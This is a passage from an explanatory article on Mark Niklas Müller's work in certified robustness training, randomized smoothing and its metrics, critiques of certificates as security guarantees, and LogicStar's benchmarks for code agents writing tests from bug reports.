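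An experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests why a precise loss is not enough. They trained a network on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3 using only the TAPS loss. It withstood attacks on 94.5% of the images tested, but they could certify its robustness on only 17.5%. Multiplying the TAPS loss by the IBP loss, with suitably weighted gradients, raised certified accuracy to 93.62%. The IBP loss estimates the worst case poorly, but it keeps the network simple enough to verify.

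### What IBP training does to a network

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), which Müller wrote with Yuhao Mao, Marc Fischer and Martin Vechev, measures this effect with propagation tightness. This is the width of the smallest box that contains all true outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP computes layer by layer. It is 1 when IBP is exact and near 0 when its bounds are almost useless. In the example network, the true margins span 0.5 and IBP's interval spans 1.5, so the ratio is one third. The paper defines tightness for networks without ReLUs and extends it to ReLU networks through a local linear approximation.

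Its main finding is that IBP's bounds are close to optimal on networks trained with IBP. Training changes the weights so that these normally loose bounds become tight, which helps explain how such a crude relaxation could outperform tighter ones. However, only a restricted set of weights gives tight bounds, and this restriction reduces accuracy. The theory also suggests that wider networks work better than deeper ones.

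Mao and colleagues later measured tightness across several training methods. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to 0. At large radii there was no clear pattern, and reducing the restriction carelessly could lower certified accuracy. This fits SABR's results, which were much better than IBP's at 2/255 but hardly better at 8/255.

### Smoothing the loss so that tight bounds work

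Balauca and colleagues went back to the original puzzle. If tight relaxations fail because their loss jumps, then smoothing the loss should make them useful. They replaced the loss L(θ) at weights θ with its average over randomly perturbed weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + e)], where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

In the one-weight example, this turns the jump at w = 0 into a slope that training can follow. They proved that the smoothed loss is continuous and differentiable for any loss that does not grow too fast, and that its local minima are less sharp. The noise level σ has to be large enough to remove bad minima but small enough not to flatten the good ones.

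Nobody can compute the average exactly, so they estimated it in two ways. PGPE compares the loss at pairs of opposite perturbations, θ + e and θ − e, and needs no gradient. RGS averages the gradients at just two perturbed points and is up to 40 times faster.

When both relaxations used PGPE, their order reversed, and DeepPoly beat IBP at every radius tested. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, switching from ordinary training to PGPE raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 90.04% to 91.53% and lowered IBP's from 91.23% to 87.02%. This is good evidence that the difficulty of optimisation explains much of the puzzle, though IBP with ordinary training still had the best result in the comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

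RGS made it possible to train larger networks. On a medium-sized network at ε = 2/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached 72.64% standard and 59.34% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP, the strongest IBP-based method, trains on a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss. It reached 70.60% and 56.36% on the same network. But DeepPoly still required too much computation for CNN7, where IBP-based methods do even better, so RGS has not replaced them in practice.

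### Where certified training stands in 2026

Researchers in certified training have often copied results for competing methods from earlier papers, even when the verifiers and time limits differed. For CTBench, Mao and colleagues implemented the main methods in one code base, corrected errors in how earlier code normalised the data between layers, tuned every method and verified all networks with MN-BAB. Almost every method improved, and the older ones often improved most. SABR's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 9.99 to 7.62 points at ε = 2/255, and from 0.16 to 0.06 points at 8/255.

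At 8/255, a better verifier would hardly help. SABR's retuned network had a certified accuracy of 35.34%, and attacks showed that it could be robust on at most 36.11% of images. The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, six methods all failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be about zero.

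Two papers from 2026 improve the trade-off through distillation, training a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) used a teacher with 88.23% standard accuracy at ε = 2/255, but a verifier could certify its robustness on only 1.2% of 500 test images. His method, CC-Dist, trains the student's last hidden layer to resemble the teacher's. Adding this kind of distillation to SABR raised its standard accuracy from 79.38% to 81.22% and its certified accuracy from 63.54% to 64.33%, although the second gain was within the experiment's uncertainty.

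*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the student to give the teacher's class probabilities even on attacked images. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the table below at radius 2/255. In a direct comparison at that radius, it certified 65.20% and CC-Dist 59.80%, but both used the settings chosen for AD-CERT. With its own settings, CC-Dist certifies over 64%.

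The table gives standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. For Kaulen and colleagues, it shows the listed setting with the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | Reported by | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 |
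| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |

Kaulen and colleagues object to comparing methods by single pairs of numbers like these. Every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so a ranking depends on which trade-off each team picked. They searched automatically for each method's Pareto front, the settings where neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. SABR was generally best for high standard accuracy at small radii, and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy.

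Their search also showed how much tuning matters. Another SABR setting reached 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255, about as good as CC-Dist. On TinyImageNet, SABR's standard accuracy rose from the original 28.85% to 40.61%, and its certified accuracy rose from 20.46% to 28.86%, higher than either distillation paper reports for its own method. The search did not include distillation, which might also gain from it.

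All of these numbers are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate images, every method's front at 2/255 was strictly worse.

They treat differences of up to half a point as noise, based on repeated training runs. By that standard, AD-CERT's 35.84% at 8/255 is no better than the 35.35% of well-tuned IBP, the oldest method in the table. SortNet's 40.39% is more than four points ahead of both. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius.

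## What a certificate guarantees and what it leaves open

Certified accuracy is a measurement on a benchmark, and Müller and his co-authors have been careful about what they conclude from it. In the abstract of PRIMA, which appears in ETH Zurich's publication list *Mark Niklas Müller*, they call formal verification "critical" for the safe adoption of neural networks. In the SABR paper's ethics statement, Müller and colleagues write that leading results on every benchmark they considered do not necessarily mean a network is robust enough for safety-critical use, and that SABR could give practitioners "a false sense of security". The two statements are consistent if verification is necessary for safe use but not sufficient. A search for Müller's views on AI risk or governance more broadly found none.

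### What one certificate covers

Müller's 2024 doctoral thesis is titled *Training and Certification of Neural Networks with Guarantees*, according to the bibliography *Mark Niklas Müller*. For image classifiers, each guarantee applies only to one trained network, one input and one set of allowed changes to that input. Fine-tuning the network changes its weights, so the old proof no longer applies. Each new photograph also needs its own proof. Certified accuracy predicts how often these proofs will succeed, but only if the new photographs resemble the test set.

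An attacker can also use a change outside the allowed set. With ε = 2/255, the certificate does not cover brightening the whole image by 3/255 or rotating it slightly, since a rotation changes many pixel values by much more than ε.

The shape of the set also matters, and some certificates cover a round ball instead of a box. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 means the squares of all the changes add up to at most 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A single value can then change from black to white and stay within the ball. But in an image with 150,528 input values, changing every value by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5, which is outside the ball.

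The property being verified may be wrong. A verifier takes the correct class from a human label, so if someone labelled a wolf as a husky, the verifier can prove that the network consistently misclassifies the wolf as a husky. PRIMA's bounds on the steering angle of the driving network DAVE leave a similar gap, because a narrow range of angles does not guarantee that the car stays on the road.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

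Certificates from PRIMA and MN-BAB are deterministic, so the property holds with certainty if the verifier has no bugs. But Horváth, Müller and colleagues point out in *Robust and Accurate* (2022) that deterministic methods are typically limited to small networks. For larger ones they use randomized smoothing. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, separately adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common class.

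If the most common class has probability p_A > 0.5 under the noise, the outcome of the vote is the same for every change with an ℓ2 distance below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Moving the input slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and this can change the probability of each class only by a limited amount. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 for p_A = 0.9 and 1.16 for p_A = 0.99.

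Researchers cannot compute p_A exactly for a large network, so they usually estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input and use a lower bound. This bound is wrong with probability at most 0.001, so on average up to ten of 10,000 certified radii could rest on an overestimate. The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to the original network, and Müller and colleagues estimate that voting increases running time by a factor of about 100.

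*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022), by Müller and his co-authors, gives a way to calculate the effect of the noise exactly for ensembles of decision stumps, so the certificates are deterministic. A decision stump is a simple model that compares a single feature with a threshold, and an ensemble combines many stumps.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Horváth and colleagues' smoothed network classified 57.2% of unmodified images correctly, while an ordinary network reached 83.4%. For each input, their system ACES checks how evenly the smoothed network spreads its scores over the classes. If the scores are concentrated enough, ACES uses the smoothed network. Otherwise it returns the ordinary network's answer without a certificate.

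An attacker could try to push an input towards the unprotected network, so ACES has to certify the choice as well as the answer. It smooths both, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. A threshold controls how many inputs go to the smoothed network:

| Threshold | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 28.2 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 35.8 |
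| 0.3 | 68.8 | 39.2 |
| 1.0 | 57.2 | 42.2 |

At a threshold of 0.1, ACES loses 3.4 points of standard accuracy, which falls to 80.0%, and gains certificates for 28.2% of images. This is a good trade, but almost two thirds of the correct answers have no certificate at this radius, and many come from a network with no robustness guarantee.

### A misleading average

Horváth and colleagues also reported the average certified radius (ACR) of ACES. ACR is the mean of R over the test set, with R counted as 0 for misclassified inputs. Müller later co-wrote *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which shows that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR and argues that researchers should stop using the metric.

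Take two equally common classes and a classifier that always answers with the first. It is wrong on half the inputs, but on the other half no amount of noise changes its answer, so p_A = 1. Only the number of noisy copies N limits the radius that researchers can certify, because N identical votes out of N prove only that p_A is probably close to 1. As N grows, the certified radius grows without limit. Sun and colleagues compare this classifier with one that is right on every input with probability 0.9 under noise (σ = 1):

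| Noisy copies N | ACR, always the same class | ACR, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice, and beyond N = 200 the useless classifier always has the higher ACR. At the usual 100,000 copies, its ACR is about 1.9, while the other classifier's cannot exceed 1.28.

The same formula favors improvements on easy inputs. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76, and an input with p_A below 0.5 contributes nothing. Sun and colleagues therefore designed a training method that exploits the metric. It discards hard training images after a warm-up phase, shows the network the easiest remaining ones more often, and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify them.

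On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this method reached an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.760, the best in the comparison, against 0.562 for plain training with Gaussian noise. Its certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was also higher (29.0% against 9.4%), but its accuracy at radius 0 was lower (59.3% against 68.7%). The established methods showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. A face recognition system trained this way could have a high ACR while consistently failing on some people's faces.

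Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers and found ten that customised the model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of the ten based that claim on ACR alone. The survey lists Müller's 2022 work on smoothing with ensembles among the papers that use ACR. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of p_A. Their criticism does not invalidate individual certificates, and they acknowledge real progress at large radii.

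### The case against certificates as security

In the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) accept the mathematics of certification but dispute the security claims that people base on it.

Their main argument is that a certificate doesn't show whether an image is clean or attacked. Researchers measure certified accuracy on test images whose correct class they know. A deployed network receives images without labels, and an attacker may already have altered them. The verifier can then prove only that the network's answer stays the same for nearby images. An altered image can lie well inside the region of the wrong class, in which case it gets a certificate too. In their extreme example, a classifier ignores its input and gives the same class with probability 0.75 everywhere. Smoothing certifies every image, although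 the classifier is useless.

They also prove a general version of the mismatch between boxes and balls. For an input with d values, a certificate of ℓp radius r leaves room for attacks of any ℓq size above

r · min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1).

For an input with 150,528 values, converting a certified ℓ2 ball to a box shrinks the protected radius by a factor of 388. An attacker can choose the kind of change and needs only one that works. Certificates usually don't cover rotations or other types of attack, such as planting hidden behaviour during training. Current radii are often too small to rule out even imperceptible changes. Certificates can also help an attacker by showing where there are no adversarial examples to find.

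Cullen and colleagues see a practical danger in the word "guarantee". An organisation that believes its model is certifiably safe may drop its other defences and end up less secure than before, which they call "security theater". They argue that partial protection is not always better than none, because a false impression of full protection can divert effort from other security measures.

Müller and his co-authors had already conceded a good part of this. They warned of false security in SABR's ethics statement, in almost the same words. Their definition of robustness specifies both the allowed changes and the correct class, and they criticised SortNet for protecting against only one type of perturbation at a time. The work on ACR goes further in one respect by showing how a metric led researchers to sacrifice hard inputs. These concessions do not cover the charge that certificates can guide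 attackers.

Defenders of certification have a good answer to the argument about labels, because a certificate can show that an attacker did not cause an error. Suppose an attacker can change each input value by at most ε, and a verifier proves that the network gives the same answer throughout the box of radius ε around the image it received. The original image must lie in that box, because no value differs by more than ε between the two images. So the network would have given the same answer without the attack, whether or not that answer is correct. Cullen and colleagues grant that predictions stay constant against an attacker whose limits are known and certified.

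This defence requires knowing the attacker's limits and running the verifier on each incoming image, which can take minutes.

Published certified accuracies count only correct answers, so the classifier that ignores its input does not undermine them either. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, such a classifier would score 10%. Showing certificates gives no extra help to attackers who have the network's weights, because they can compute the certificates on their own. For attackers without the weights, Cullen and colleagues themselves propose showing certificates only to trusted users.

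Not all verification depends on labelled images. Katz and colleagues proved collision-avoidance properties that cover whole ranges of situations, and engineers can check those properties against the system's requirements. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion focuses more on classifiers.

These answers support the individual certificate's value as evidence, but they do much less to address the worry about how buyers and managers will understand it. Comparable information about cost and performance is part of the remedy. Cullen and colleagues give VNN-COMP as an example of how to provide it, citing the 2022 edition, which Müller co-organised. They add that VNN-COMP does not cover randomized smoothing.

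### From proofs to tests

At LogicStar, Müller now works on code agents, which are language models with tools for searching, editing and running code. This work uses tests where his earlier research used proofs.

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) measures whether agents can turn a bug report into a test. It contains 1,983 reports from popular Python projects, each with the developers' accepted fix. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes after the fix, so it reproduces the bug. An agent succeeds if it writes at least one such test and none of its tests fail on the fixed code.

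SWE-Agent, an agent designed to repair code, succeeded on 15.9% of a subset of 276 reports, and on 18.5% when told to run its tests before submitting them. LIBRO, a specialised test-generation method, succeeded on 14.1%. These runs used GPT-4 and are now mainly of historical interest, since coding agents have improved greatly.

The more lasting idea is to use such tests to filter fixes. Mündler and colleagues had SWE-Agent write both a fix and tests for each bug, and kept a fix only if every test passed after it was applied. Precision, the share of kept fixes that were correct, more than doubled to 47.8%, but the filter discarded four out of five correct fixes (20% recall). SWE-Agent had correctly fixed 50 of the 276 bugs, so at these rates the filter would keep 21 fixes, about ten of them correct.

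Mündler and colleagues suggest that generated tests can serve as "formal specifications", and LogicStar's *We Study Where Agents Fail. Then We Design Around It* (2026) describes the benchmark's task as writing tests that "prove a fix actually works". By the standard of Müller's earlier papers, a passing test is not a proof. Suppose a calendar program wrongly rejects 29 February, and the test tries 29 February 2024. A fix that makes an exception for 2024 passes, but the program still rejects 29 February 2028. A passing test shows only that the program works on the case tested, just as a failed attack on an image classifier shows only that the classifier is correct on the images the attack tried.

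The number of paths through a program is exponential, like the number of cases in verifying a ReLU network, so Mündler and colleagues count executed lines instead. Even when SWE-Agent with the extra instruction reproduced the bug, its tests ran only 69.4% of the lines that the developers' fix changed. The tests can also encode a misreading of the bug report, which is comparable to a wrong label. In the filtering experiment, the same agent wrote the fix and the tests, so one misunderstanding could affect both.

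LogicStar addresses this last problem in its 2026 principles, arguing that ground truth should come from a customer's repositories, engineers and production outcomes, not from a language model grading its own work. The company measures what agents catch and miss, and compares every new model, prompt or tool on the same history before wider use. It recommends reducing human review only where the evidence supports it. In a November 2026 post, it described splitting the decision to accept a change into narrow checks, with stricter rules for changes that could do more damage and human help where the agent gets stuck.

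LogicStar reports that at customers using advanced AI code review, human review appears not to change production outcomes for 78% to 93% of proposed code changes, which leaves 7% to 22% where it may matter. Like certified accuracy, this statistical evidence carries over to new cases only if they resemble the old ones, but it comes without a proof for any single case. Production outcomes also reveal only faults that have already caused trouble, so a change that introduced a security hole nobody has yet exploited would count as a success.
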